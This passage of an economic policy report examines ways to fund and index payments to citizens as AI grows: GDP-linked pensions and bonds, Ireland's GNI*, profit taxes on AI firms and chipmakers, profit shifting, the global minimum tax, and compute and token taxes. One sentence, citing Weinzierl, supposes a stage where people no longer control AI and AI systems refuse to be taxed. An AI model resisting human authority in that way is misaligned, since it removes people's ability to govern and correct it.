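A consumption tax raises nothing from income that isn't spent on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood note that even if people remain in charge, the few owners of the AI industry might already have nearly everything they want and reinvest the rest of their income. If household spending fell to half of output, funding a payment of 10 percent of GDP would require a consumption tax of 20 percent. The rate would have to be 50 percent if spending fell to a fifth of output, and 100 percent if it fell to a tenth.

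If a consumption tax funds the payment, tying the payment to consumption as well would keep it fully funded, but it would shrink as a share of output whenever consumption grew more slowly than output. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while consumption rises only from 67 to 80. A payment equal to the revenue from a 15 percent consumption tax would grow from about 10 to 12, falling from 10 percent of output to 6 percent. A payment tied to GDP would grow to 20, but the tax would still raise only 12.

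In Korinek and Lockwood's model of the final stage, an AI system owns all the capital, and people consume only what a tax on that capital raises. A consumption tax would then only take back part of the payments that tax funds. The best annual tax rate on the capital is about 4 percent in the simplest version of the model, and about 11 percent if the capital earns 20 percent a year and people are less willing to put off consumption.

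Weinzierl is less worried about this stage as long as people remain in charge of AI. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, and the public would have even more reason to demand such taxes if AI made a few owners extremely rich. If people are no longer in charge, Weinzierl asks why AI systems would allow anyone to tax them, a problem that no choice of indicator solves.

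### Italian pensions that follow GDP

Italy has tied pensions to GDP since a 1995 reform. Employees and employers together pay 33 percent of salary, and the pension agency records the amount in a personal account. The account is only a record of what the worker is owed, because the contributions go straight to current pensioners. Each year the agency raises the balance by the average growth of nominal GDP, meaning GDP in current prices, over the previous five years. At retirement it multiplies the balance by a factor that depends on age, recently about 5.6 percent at 67, to get the yearly pension. A balance of €300,000 would give about €16,800 a year. After that, the pension is indexed to prices.

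By 2014 the long recession had pushed the five-year average slightly below zero, so the formula was due to shrink balances. In 2015 the government decreed that balances could never fall. Later increases were to be reduced to offset any such protection, but the government waived the reduction the first time.

AI would strain the system in a different way. In outcome A, the balances the agency owes would double along with GDP, while contributions, at 33 percent of wages, would fall by a third, from 19.8 to 13.2. Because entitlement would still depend on wages, young people who never found a job would have no balance for a GDP index to increase.

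### Argentina's GDP-linked securities

Argentina attached GDP-linked securities to the new bonds it gave creditors in 2005 and 2010 in exchange for bonds it had stopped paying. The government expected long-run growth of 3 percent, while some creditors hoped for 4.5 or 5 percent, and the securities let them share in any growth above the official forecast. The High Court judge Picken (2023), in *Palladian Partners v Argentina*, set out the terms. A year's payment fell due only if three conditions held:

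- Real GDP, which leaves out price changes, was above a forecast level written into the contract.
- Real GDP had grown faster than the forecast for that year.
- Total payments stayed within 48 percent of the securities' face value.

The size of Argentina's payments depended on how far nominal GDP exceeded its forecast. The country paid about $10 billion in all, and nothing for 2009 and 2012, when growth was too low.

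The dispute concerned 2013. In March 2014 Argentina's statistics office began to measure real GDP in 2004 prices instead of 1993 prices, a routine update that the International Monetary Fund had been demanding. The new series showed 2013 growth of 2.93 percent, below the 3.22 percent implied by the contract's forecast in 1993 prices, so the government announced that it owed nothing.

The contract provided for such a change. It told officials to multiply the forecast for each year by the ratio of real GDP in new prices to real GDP in old prices "for such Reference Year". Argentina wanted to use the 2012 ratio for every later year, which would have kept the growth forecast at 3.22 percent. The investors wanted to use each year's own ratio. If Y is actual output in 1993 prices, B is the forecast and r is the ratio, their test for 2013 was

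(Y₂₀₁₃ × r₂₀₁₃) ÷ (Y₂₀₁₂ × r₂₀₁₂) > (B₂₀₁₃ × r₂₀₁₃) ÷ (B₂₀₁₂ × r₂₀₁₂)

The ratios cancel, so the investors' reading compares growth in 1993 prices with the original forecast, regardless of the new series. Picken agreed with the investors and did not rule on their alternative claim that Argentina had produced the new data in bad faith. The court awarded them €1.33 billion plus interest, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities* (2023). The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to City AM's *UK Supreme Court rejects hearing of Argentina’s £1bn bond case*. A New York judge ruled for Argentina on a $650 million claim for the same year, according to *SC Obtains Win Republic Argentina 650 Million Dispute Over GDP Linked Securities* by Sullivan & Cromwell, Argentina's lawyers.

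The London court also ordered Argentina to keep publishing GDP in 1993 prices for 2014 onward (the investors' *Application Notice*, 2026), which has led to another dispute. In March 2026 the investors stated that Argentina's new series started from a 2013 level 12.5 percent below the one the court had found, and that about €1.6 billion of the judgment remained unpaid (Quinn Emanuel's *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants*, 2026). They are claiming another €1.58 billion for 2017, 2021 and 2022.

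So much money was at stake because the contract paid in full if growth was just above a threshold and nothing if it was just below. A payment set as a share of GDP has no such threshold. A difference of 0.29 percentage points in measured growth would change a $9,000 payment by about $26, so a recipient would have little reason to sue.

Greece issued GDP-linked securities in 2012 but avoided a long commitment by reserving the right to buy them back. In 2026 the High Court confirmed that Greece had used this right correctly, according to *Greece Secures Landmark Ruling in €62 Billion GDP-Linked Securities Case* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, Greece's own lawyers. Citizens receiving indexed payments would usually have even less protection than these investors, because a legislature can repeal a payment that rests on an ordinary law.

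### Falling prices, free services and revisions

If AI cut prices sharply, a payment indexed to nominal GDP would grow much more slowly in dollars than one indexed to real GDP. In outcome C, a payment of 10 percent of nominal GDP rises only from 10 to 12, although it buys twice as much. If its dollar amount followed real GDP instead, it would reach 20, or 16.7 percent of output. When prices rise, a payment indexed to real GDP becomes a smaller share of output. With real growth of 2 percent and inflation of 3 percent, a payment that grows by 2 percent a year in dollars shrinks from 10 percent of output to 5.5 percent in twenty years. Nominal GDP is therefore the right index for keeping the payment at a constant share of output.

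It still has two weaknesses when prices fall. If prices fell faster than output grew, the payment would shrink in dollars, and people with fixed mortgage payments would struggle even though groceries were cheaper. Recipients may also buy a different mix of goods and services from the economy-wide average. Suppose a household in outcome C spends half its budget on rent, which rises by 30 percent, while everything else it buys becomes 40 percent cheaper. Its payment buys only about 26 percent more, even though real output has doubled.

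GDP also misses much of what people get free or nearly free. If a $20 AI subscription replaces a $300 tax adviser, GDP falls by $280 unless the customer spends the savings on something else. This is a smaller problem for a payment scheme than for measuring well-being, because the customer already has the benefit and there is no extra income for the government to share out.

A more awkward gap is in how GDP counts things that nobody sells. Statisticians generally value software that a company writes for its own use at its production cost, mostly programmers' pay, and they value many public services similarly. If AI wrote the same software at a tenth of the cost, measured investment in it would fall by 90 percent. The company's higher profits would eventually show up in GDP through what it sells, but a school or tax office that did more with fewer staff might appear to produce less.

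Statistical revisions can change GDP figures by more than a year's growth. When Nigeria updated its GDP statistics in 2014, the new estimate for 2013 was 89 percent higher than the old one. A payment of 10 percent of GDP would have almost doubled although nobody had become richer. International guidelines recommend updating base prices at least every five to ten years, so a lasting scheme would face such revisions repeatedly. Lawmakers could avoid sudden jumps by raising last year's payment by the growth rate, using the newest series for both years. Argentina's experience suggests that they should include a worked example of the calculation in the law.

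Payments also lag output, because officials need a full year's figures before they can calculate them. The lag hardly matters at today's growth rates, but if nominal GDP grew by 15 percent a year, a payment set at 10 percent of last year's output would be only 8.7 percent of this year's.

### Whose output? The Irish case

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015. Employment had grown by less than 3 percent. A few multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, so the earnings from these assets counted as Irish output. Aircraft leasing companies also added to the growth. A payment set at a fixed share of GDP would have risen by about a quarter, even though most of the extra income belonged to foreign shareholders.

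Economists usually correct for this distortion with gross national income, which subtracts profits that belong to foreign owners. In Ireland that removed only part of it, because companies deduct depreciation, the yearly loss in value of their assets, before calculating profits. The depreciation on the relocated patents therefore remained in gross national income, although no one in Ireland received it.

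An expert group led by the governor of Ireland's central bank proposed a corrected measure, modified gross national income (GNI*), which the statistics office began publishing in 2017. It subtracts depreciation on relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft, and the retained profits of companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland. In 2016, GDP was about €276 billion and GNI* about €189 billion. Distributing 10 percent of GDP that year would have given each person about €5,800, compared with about €4,000 for 10 percent of GNI*.

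AI could produce the same distortion elsewhere, because a company can assign a trained model, as intellectual property, to a subsidiary in another country. A country that hosts foreign-owned data centers would also count their full earnings in its GDP, including the part that replaces worn-out chips. Growiec and colleagues exclude the earnings of foreign-owned capital from a country's disposable income, and an indicator for a national payment should do the same. Subtracting depreciation on chips would also bring the indicator closer to what residents can spend.

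Such corrections require statisticians to judge which assets to exclude and to revisit the list as companies change their structures, which gives governments more room to influence the result. GNI* still includes the corporate tax that foreign companies pay in Ireland, because that money goes to the Irish treasury.

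## Can payments be tied to corporate profits?

Corporate income tax gives governments a share of capital income even when the shareholders live abroad, as many do in Ireland's case. A legislature could build an indexed payment on it by promising citizens a fixed part of whatever the tax brings in:

payment per person = payout share × tax rate × taxable profit ÷ population

A payment set as a share of corporate tax revenue could never outgrow its funding, but today it would be small. If the US government had paid out all of its fiscal 2026 corporate income tax, each resident would have received about $1,120, a little over 1 percent of output per person. A payment worth 10 percent of output would need roughly eight times as much revenue.

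Taxable profit is a company's sales minus the deductions the law allows for wages, materials, interest and wear on equipment. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that Congress can rewrite tax law by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. A payment linked to corporate tax would therefore change whenever Congress changed a deduction, even if companies earned the same amount.

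### Taxing only pure profit

Korinek and Lockwood would tax pure profit heavily and leave the normal return on investment untaxed. In theory, a cash-flow tax can do this by letting a company deduct the full cost of an investment at once, instead of over several years, and allowing no deduction for interest.

Suppose the tax rate is 25 percent, the normal return is 5 percent, and a company buys a $100 machine. The deduction saves it $25 in tax, so its owners put up only $75. If the machine brings in $105 a year later, the tax takes $26.25 and the owners keep $78.75, which is 5 percent more than they put in. The government ends up with what its $25 would have grown to at 5 percent, so it has raised nothing. If the machine brings in $130, the owners earn 30 percent, as they would have without the tax, and the government gets $32.50. That is $6.25 more than in the first case, a quarter of the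 $25 of pure profit.

This works only if the government also shares in the losses. If ten startups each invest $100, nine fail and one brings in $1,200, the investors as a group earn 20 percent, which may be no more than they required for the risk. A 50 percent levy on the winner's $1,100 gain would take $550 and leave the group with a loss of $350. A 50 percent cash-flow tax with full refunds would instead return $50 to each startup when it invests and take $600 from the winner. The investors would put up a net $500, receive $600 and still earn 20 percent. Korinek and Lockwood consider this equal treatment of gains and losses difficult to implement, and most governments do not send checks to loss-making companies.

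A cruder option is to tax only returns above a set threshold. With an 8 percent allowance, a company with $1 billion of capital and $300 million of profit would pay the levy on $220 million. The windfall clause, a voluntary pledge by AI companies, also uses profit brackets. Korinek and Lockwood find a case for taxing pure profit and normal returns together if a tax office cannot tell them apart. When a government cannot raise its consumption tax far enough, the presence of pure profit raises the best single tax rate on capital, especially if a few people own most of the assets that earn that profit.

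The amount such a levy raises depends heavily on who receives the gains from AI. In the invented economy described earlier, a 50 percent levy on pure profit would raise 4 percent of output in the base year. It would raise 17.5 percent in outcome A, where a few AI companies keep their prices high, but only 2.5 percent in outcome B, where the owners of scarce hardware collect the gains.

### Where the profit appeared in late 2026

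The companies that sell AI to the public are still losing money. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier, but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). NVIDIA, which designs many of the chips that run AI, made an operating profit that autumn larger than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

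| Latest quarter, 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Result per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (to September, adjusted) | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn | −$109 |
| Anthropic (to September) | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | −$3 |
| NVIDIA (to October 25) | $115.8bn | $77.5bn | $67 |

NVIDIA's figures come from its own results. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are less comparable, because OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out some costs and Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners. Excluding stock-based pay and $2 billion in charges for an employee donation program, Anthropic made an operating profit of 15 percent of revenue. But a 10 percent levy on reported operating profit would have collected $7.75 billion from NVIDIA and nothing from either developer.

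Most of the developers' money goes to the companies that supply their compute. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors). Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to its stock market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

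The cloud companies in turn buy chips, and a hypothetical example shows how this affects the tax base. Customers pay a developer $100, the developer pays a cloud company $150 for computing, and the cloud company spends $200 on chips that cost the chipmaker $66 to produce. If the cloud company deducts the full cost of the chips immediately, it and the developer each lose $50, while the chipmaker earns $134. Their combined taxable profit is $34. A government that taxes profitable companies without compensating those with losses would tax $134, and a country that is home to the developer and the cloud company, but not the chipmaker, would collect nothing.

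Much of NVIDIA's profit is probably pure profit. If its business tied up $500 billion and investors required 10 percent a year, the normal return would be $12.5 billion a quarter, leaving $65 billion in pure profit. Korinek and Lockwood note that a tax on the extraordinary profits of chipmakers would be an efficient source of revenue, unlike a tax on companies that own compute. But some of NVIDIA's profit is a reward for earlier bets on AI chips that could have failed.

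Companies that use AI may also gain. If one accounting firm uses it to cut costs by 30 percent, it keeps the saving as profit. Once its rivals do the same, price competition passes the saving on to clients. A general profit tax applies while the saving is still profit, and it does not require deciding which profits came from AI, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes as hard to do.

Investors expect the developers to earn large profits eventually. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its IPO, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A payment linked to profits would not grow until those profits arrived, but shareholders have already become richer.

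### How taxable profit stays low while value grows

US corporate tax revenue fell by about a sixth in fiscal 2026 while profits soared. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that AI spending is a big reason. The 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the first year. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were on course to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). If $300 billion of that were US equipment, deducting it all at once instead of a fifth each year would cut the companies' first-year tax by about $50 billion.

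Companies tied to data center construction received $83 billion in tax breaks in 2025, nearly half of the total for all companies. *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year* (Groz 2026) lists them. Meta paid 3.5 percent of its 2025 profits in federal income tax, according to *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, by ITEP, a Washington research group that often criticizes corporate tax breaks. *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%* (Gioino 2026) gives a lower figure, and both are far below the statutory rate of 21 percent. Meta also claims a research credit on data center equipment. When senators questioned this, the company answered that the facilities require real experimentation.

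Immediate deduction only postpones tax on any one machine, because the company has nothing left to deduct in later years. But a company that invests more every year can keep postponing. Let K be its capital, r the yearly return on that capital after wear, and g the rate at which the capital grows. Its earnings before any deduction for equipment are the return plus wear, and it spends enough to replace the wear and add gK. With immediate deduction and no borrowing, the wear cancels out:

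taxable profit = (r − g) × K

If capital of 100 earns 20 percent a year and grows by 30 percent, the owners earn 20 but can deduct the 30 they invest, so taxable profit is −10. After ten years the capital is 1,379. If growth then slows to 5 percent, taxable profit jumps to 207. A government that distributed a share of the tax on these profits would pay nothing during the decade when AI was spreading fastest and a great deal afterward.

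Past losses would delay the tax revenue further, because most tax systems let a company subtract them from later profits. In this example the losses add up to 426, enough to cancel almost exactly two years of taxable profit after growth slows. US law limits the subtraction to 80 percent of a year's taxable profit, so the company would pay some tax sooner and use up its losses over three years.

Borrowing can make the tax negative. Suppose a company borrows $100 at 5 percent to buy servers that bring in $105 a year later, so it earns nothing above its costs. At a 21 percent tax rate, deducting the servers saves it $21 immediately. When the $105 comes in, the company deducts $5 of interest and owes $21 in tax on the remaining $100. It has had free use of $21 for a year, worth about $1. Korinek and Lockwood describe such cases as a subsidy, and Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy*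 warns that the incentive to borrow for AI data centers raises financial risks.

Competition also lowers profit, by pushing companies to cut prices. OpenAI has regained momentum partly through aggressive price cuts, and Anthropic lost about $600 million of quarterly revenue to price reductions and discounts, according to Nolan. Customers gain what the companies give up, so competition is also a form of redistribution. Korinek and Lockwood list stronger antitrust enforcement as one way to deal with monopoly profit. But people gain in proportion to what they buy, so those with little money to spend gain least. A profit-linked payment would not make up the difference, because competition would also keep it from growing.

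### Ireland's windfall

Ireland has the opposite problem of too much taxable profit, most of it from a few foreign companies. Its corporate tax receipts grew from €4.6 billion in 2014 to €28.1 billion in 2024, not counting the back taxes that the EU's highest court ordered Apple to pay. They passed €30 billion in 2025. If the state had distributed a tenth of the receipts, each resident would have received about €99 in 2014 and €522 in 2024, so the payments would have grown much faster than the domestic economy.

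Ten companies pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax. Most are American technology and pharmaceutical groups that hold patents and other intellectual property there, so a decision by one company, or a change in US law, could cut receipts by billions of euros. The finance ministry treats roughly half of the receipts as a windfall unexplained by domestic economic activity.

Since 2024 the law has required the government to save some of the money. Each year until 2035 it must put 0.8 percent of GDP into the Future Ireland Fund. This fund is meant to help with the costs of an aging population and climate change, and it cannot pay anything out before 2041. From 2025 to 2030 the government must also put €2 billion a year into a fund for infrastructure, climate and nature. With GDP of around €560 billion, the two deposits total about €6.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of the corporate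 tax received in 2024.

The deposit is tied to GDP, although the money comes from corporate tax. If a large taxpayer left, tax revenue could fall by far more than GDP, and the government would have to find the money elsewhere or use its legal power to reduce the deposit. The rest of the windfall pays for ordinary spending. Without it, and without the Apple money, the 2024 budget would have been in deficit.

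Nobody in Ireland receives a check from either fund. A dividend linked to the tax would have had the same flaw as one linked to Irish GDP, because both would have risen whenever a company moved its patents to Dublin. Ireland's gains from such moves came at other countries' expense.

### When foreign companies own the AI

A country that buys its AI from abroad has little AI profit to tax. Suppose a British company stops paying £100 million in wages and buys AI services for the same sum. If the government was collecting 35 percent of those wages in taxes, it loses £35 million. The AI company's British subsidiary reports £100 million in sales, then deducts £15 million for local staff and £80 million as a licence fee to the parent that owns the model. Britain taxes the remaining £5 million at 25 percent and collects £1.25 million.

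Economists call it profit shifting when a company sets such internal fees mainly to move profit to a country with lower taxes. Tax rules require the parent and subsidiary to charge each other what unrelated companies would, but a unique AI model has no market price. If a company really did build its model in California, the rules assign most of the profit there even without any manipulation.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulates a country like Britain that imports all its AI. In the long run, the foreign owner's pure profit settles at about 13 percent of the country's output and leaves each year as a licence fee. Corporate tax raises almost nothing, because the fee is deductible and competition erodes the profit on the machines that stay in the country. Foreigners gradually use the money to buy up the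 country's capital.

| Policy in the simulation | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax alone | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid back to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The robot tax collects money because robots are physically in the country, but it does not apply to the licence fee. A tax on dividends sent abroad would do little better while the owners reinvest most of their earnings. These figures are based on the assumption that AI's owners can charge a large markup indefinitely, so strong competition among developers would shrink both the problem and the revenue. Wossnig presents them as a ranking of policies, not a forecast. The ranking changes for a country whose own residents own the AI, because ordinary taxes on dividends, capital gains and wealth can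 reach the profit.

Tax treaties also limit taxes on licence fees paid abroad. Under the agreement between the United States and Britain, neither country normally taxes royalties paid to the other's residents. Many AI subscriptions may count as ordinary purchases of a service rather than as royalties.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits of multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, led the negotiations. The European Union, Britain and Japan began applying the tax in 2024. If a group pays 12.5 percent on €1 billion of profit in Ireland, it owes another €25 million, which Ireland can collect. If Ireland doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the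 group operates can.

The tax exempts an amount of profit based on the group's payroll and the value of its buildings and equipment. This exemption will settle at 5 percent of each by 2033. The tax therefore falls mainly on profit above a modest normal return, though an AI company that owns many data centers would get a large exemption.

The OECD's global minimum tax does little for a country where a company has only customers, because the extra tax goes to the place where the company books its profit, to its home country or to places where it has staff and equipment. The United States has also won an exemption. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force there. Congress then considered raising taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it saw as unfair to American companies, but dropped the idea after the other G7 members accepted an exemption in June. The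 wider group of countries approved the exemption in January 2026, on the ground that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Other governments can still top up the tax on profits that American groups book within their borders, but no longer on profits they book elsewhere.

### Taxing where the customers are

The 2021 agreement had a second part, which would have applied to groups with revenue above €20 billion and profit above 10 percent of revenue. Countries would have divided a quarter of the profit above that 10 percent according to where the final customers were, and each would have taxed its share. Applied to NVIDIA's latest quarter, the formula would have reallocated about $16.5 billion. A country with 3 percent of the sales and a 25 percent tax rate would have received about $124 million. OpenAI would have owed nothing because it made a loss. The second part could not take effect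 in practice without the United States, which never ratified it.

Several governments have instead taxed digital companies on their local revenue. Britain charges 2 percent on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. An AI subscription does not clearly fit any of those three categories. The tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25, less than £12 per resident. A revenue tax also applies whether or not a company makes a profit. A 3 percent rate takes a fifth of the profit of a company with a 15 percent margin and a twentieth of the profit of one with a 60 percent margin, and it adds to the losses of a company like OpenAI.

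The US government objects that these taxes single out American companies, and it has threatened tariffs in response. India ended its levy on online advertising in April 2025. Canada cancelled a 3 percent tax that June, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain kept its tax in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States, and France still charges 3 percent. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, which removed the fastest means of retaliation. But US trade law still allows tariffs after a formal investigation of foreign practices, so a country that relied on a digital tax to fund its citizens' payments would still risk them.

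Korinek and Lockwood accept digital services taxes as a form of consumption tax, but they would exempt business purchases because taxing those discourages companies from using productive tools. They apply the same principle to taxes on tokens. In an AI-importing country, though, this exemption would remove most of the base of Wossnig's levy, which taxes what domestic companies pay to foreign AI owners. Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid slowing investment, while Wossnig simulates a country that is losing income and capital to other countries.

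A border-adjusted cash-flow tax would tax the same payments without singling out digital companies. It exempts exports and allows no deduction for imports, so the British company in the example could not deduct its £100 million AI bill. At a 25 percent rate, its tax would rise by £25 million, compared with the £1.25 million that ordinary corporate tax collects from the supplier. Domestic customers could bear much of that cost through higher prices, unless the currency rose enough to make imports cheaper. US House Republicans proposed such a tax in 2016, but party leaders abandoned it the following year after opposition from large retailers and other importers.

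## Can payments be tied to compute or tokens?

A developer that makes a loss owes no profit tax, but it still buys or rents chips, runs calculations on them and bills its customers. A government could tax any of these activities now and pay citizens a fixed share of the revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes separate taxes on AI chips, cloud computing, tokens and the revenue of AI companies. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that some progressives were floating token taxes and an excise tax on data centers' energy use before the US midterm elections. *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, says that taxes on compute and tokens deserve serious study, although they would directly reduce the company's revenue and profit.

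Few of these proposals would entitle citizens to any of the money. A US bill introduced in 2026 would tax tokens to fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Its revenue might grow with AI use, but nobody would receive a set share of it.

### Four different levies

People often use "compute tax" and "token tax" loosely for levies that behave quite differently.

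| Levy on | What the tax office measures | What shrinks the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that companies buy or own | Companies stop expanding their data centers |
| Computing operations | Calculations that the chips perform | Models need fewer calculations for the same work |
| Tokens | Units of text or data that a model reads and writes | Developers redefine tokens, or models need fewer of them |
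| AI revenue | Money that customers pay | Prices fall faster than use grows |

At present a levy on chips would raise more than a levy on AI services. NVIDIA's sales in its latest quarter were about $463 billion annualized, so a 10 percent levy would raise about $46 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together sold $27 billion of AI services in the third quarter, or $108 billion annualized, so the same rate would raise less than $11 billion. Both sales figures are worldwide, so no single country could collect that much.

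Chip sales are much larger because companies are building capacity ahead of demand. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A payment tied to this spending would have grown about ninetyfold in three years on an annualized basis. It would also fall when the building boom ended, even if the finished data centers were earning more than ever, because a levy on purchases tracks investment rather than income. An annual tax on chips in use would be steadier.

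Payments could be tied to electricity use as a proxy for computing operations. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data center electricity use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Utilities already meter the power, but separating AI from a data center's other uses is much harder, and companies may move to places with lower taxes. More efficient chips would also reduce revenue without reducing the value of their output.

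How the tax rate is set matters as much as what is taxed. A per-unit tax charges a fixed amount for each chip, operation or token, as fuel duty does for each gallon. A percentage tax charges a share of the price, as sales tax does.

### A fixed tax when prices fall 13-fold a year

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose the price of tokens from a model of a given quality starts at $10 per million and falls at the same rate. A government tax of $0.50 per million tokens would add 5 percent to the starting price.

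| | Price per million tokens | Fixed tax | Fixed tax as a share of price | 5 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | $0.50 | 5% | $0.50 |
| After 1 year | $0.77 | $0.50 | 65% | $0.04 |
| After 2 years | $0.06 | $0.50 | 845% | $0.003 |

The fixed tax exceeds the price after about 14 months. By the end of the second year, customers would pay more than nine times the untaxed price. Most would switch to untaxed foreign providers, run a model on their own machines or stop using AI for low-value work, and the revenue would collapse.

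Average prices fall more slowly than this because many customers move to newer, more expensive models. The businesses in the Ramp data described earlier paid 41 percent less per million tokens after about five months, equivalent to roughly a 3.5-fold fall per year. At that pace, the same tax would exceed the price in a little over two years.

Lawmakers could write a falling tax rate into the law, but they would have to guess how fast to lower it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that token prices fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. By another estimate, the cost of solving problems falls 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Officials could instead reset the rate every month to 5 percent of the current average price. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the tax would rise to only about 6.2 percent of the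 price before the next reset. But this would be nearly the same as a percentage tax and would require more paperwork.

A fixed tax also distorts the choice between models. A tax of $0.50 adds 5 percent to the price of a $10 model and doubles the price of a $0.50 model, so it falls hardest on cheap models and the people who rely on them.

A percentage tax never exceeds the price, but its revenue depends on spending, which is price times quantity. If the price falls 13-fold and use grows 13-fold, revenue stays the same, and a payment funded by it shrinks relative to a growing economy. If use grows 50-fold instead, revenue almost quadruples.

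### When the taxpayer defines the unit

A token has no standard size. Each developer uses a program called a tokenizer to cut text into tokens, and one tokenizer may treat a long word as a single token while another cuts it into four. If a developer changes its tokenizer so that a 1,000-token document becomes an 800-token one, the per-token tax on that document falls by 20 percent, although the customer receives the same service. The developer can raise its price per token by 25 percent to keep the customer's bill the same, in which case a tax set as a percentage of the bill would collect as much as before.

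The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token. According to Wossnig's summary, the commentator Dave Friedman objected that a token is an internal accounting unit, not a measure of value, work or energy, and that the company paying the tax controls the count.

The number of tokens a task needs can also change as models improve. Suppose an early model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it finds an error in a contract, and a better one needs only 2,000. The per-token tax falls by 80 percent, but finding the error is worth just as much to the client. Longer reasoning would likewise raise the tax on the same answer. Developers could also stop billing by the token and charge by the month or by the completed task.

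A uniform per-token tax would also charge Hindi speakers more than English speakers for the same help, because the same sentence often takes more tokens in Hindi.

### The proposal to tax tokens at the point of sale

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge on model use, collected when the provider sells the tokens. The three Oxford researchers ask their field to make the tax a research priority but do not offer a finished design. Despite its name, the tax is a percentage of the bill. At a 10 percent rate, a provider that charges $1 owes the government $0.10. The tax would apply only to companies above a revenue threshold and only to final consumption, so a company buying a chatbot for business use would not pay it.

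A government collects the tax where the customer is. Irwin and colleagues consider this a main advantage because a country without AI companies or data centers still receives revenue when its residents use AI. Companies can more easily avoid a tax on automation or corporate profit by running the model in a low-tax country.

To stop providers from underreporting, they would make the cloud company that runs the model act as an intermediary between the provider and the tax office. It would check each provider's figures in up to three stages:

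- **Outside checks.** The cloud company compares the provider's reported token count with its own logs. Cloud companies already record how much compute a customer uses and for what kind of work.
- **Norm rates.** If the count cannot be verified, the provider pays according to the average use for that type of model, with separate rates for different languages. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil companies.
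- **Inside checks.** If that also fails, the law requires the provider to show auditors how the model generated its output.

Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as highly auditable, but they acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems of the outside checks or the norm rates. For now, only the inside checks would work, and companies would resist those to protect their intellectual property. They describe how a provider could cheat by splitting the same text into fewer tokens, secretly substituting a cheaper model, or hiding the tokens a model uses while reasoning. A company that runs a downloaded open model on its own chips has no bill and no cloud provider to report its use. To find such companies, they suggest an international registry of advanced chips.

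Much of this machinery seems unnecessary for the proposed tax. A 10 percent tax on a $1 million purchase is $100,000 however many tokens the customer bought, so the tax office needs to check invoices, as it already does for sales taxes. It needs token counts only for a per-unit rate or a norm rate.

The same confusion affects their argument for taxing tokens instead of computing operations. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then halves the number of operations this takes. Revenue from a tax on operations would fall by half, although the code is just as valuable. They argue that revenue from a token tax would stay constant. That is true of a fixed sum per token, but revenue from their percentage tax would also fall by half if competition forced the developer to pass on the saving through lower prices. Irwin and colleagues concede that operations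 may be easier to audit, and they would welcome a combination of the two taxes.

They also address the objection that higher taxes could drive AI companies abroad, proposing exemptions for small firms and a gradual start once AI profits become very large. Taxing AI could also slow the fall in prices that makes people use more of it. They would let use spread before the tax began, and they consider unemployment and stagnant wages a greater danger than somewhat higher prices. They argue that the bureaucracy would cost very little compared with the revenue that governments stand to lose, but they give no figures.

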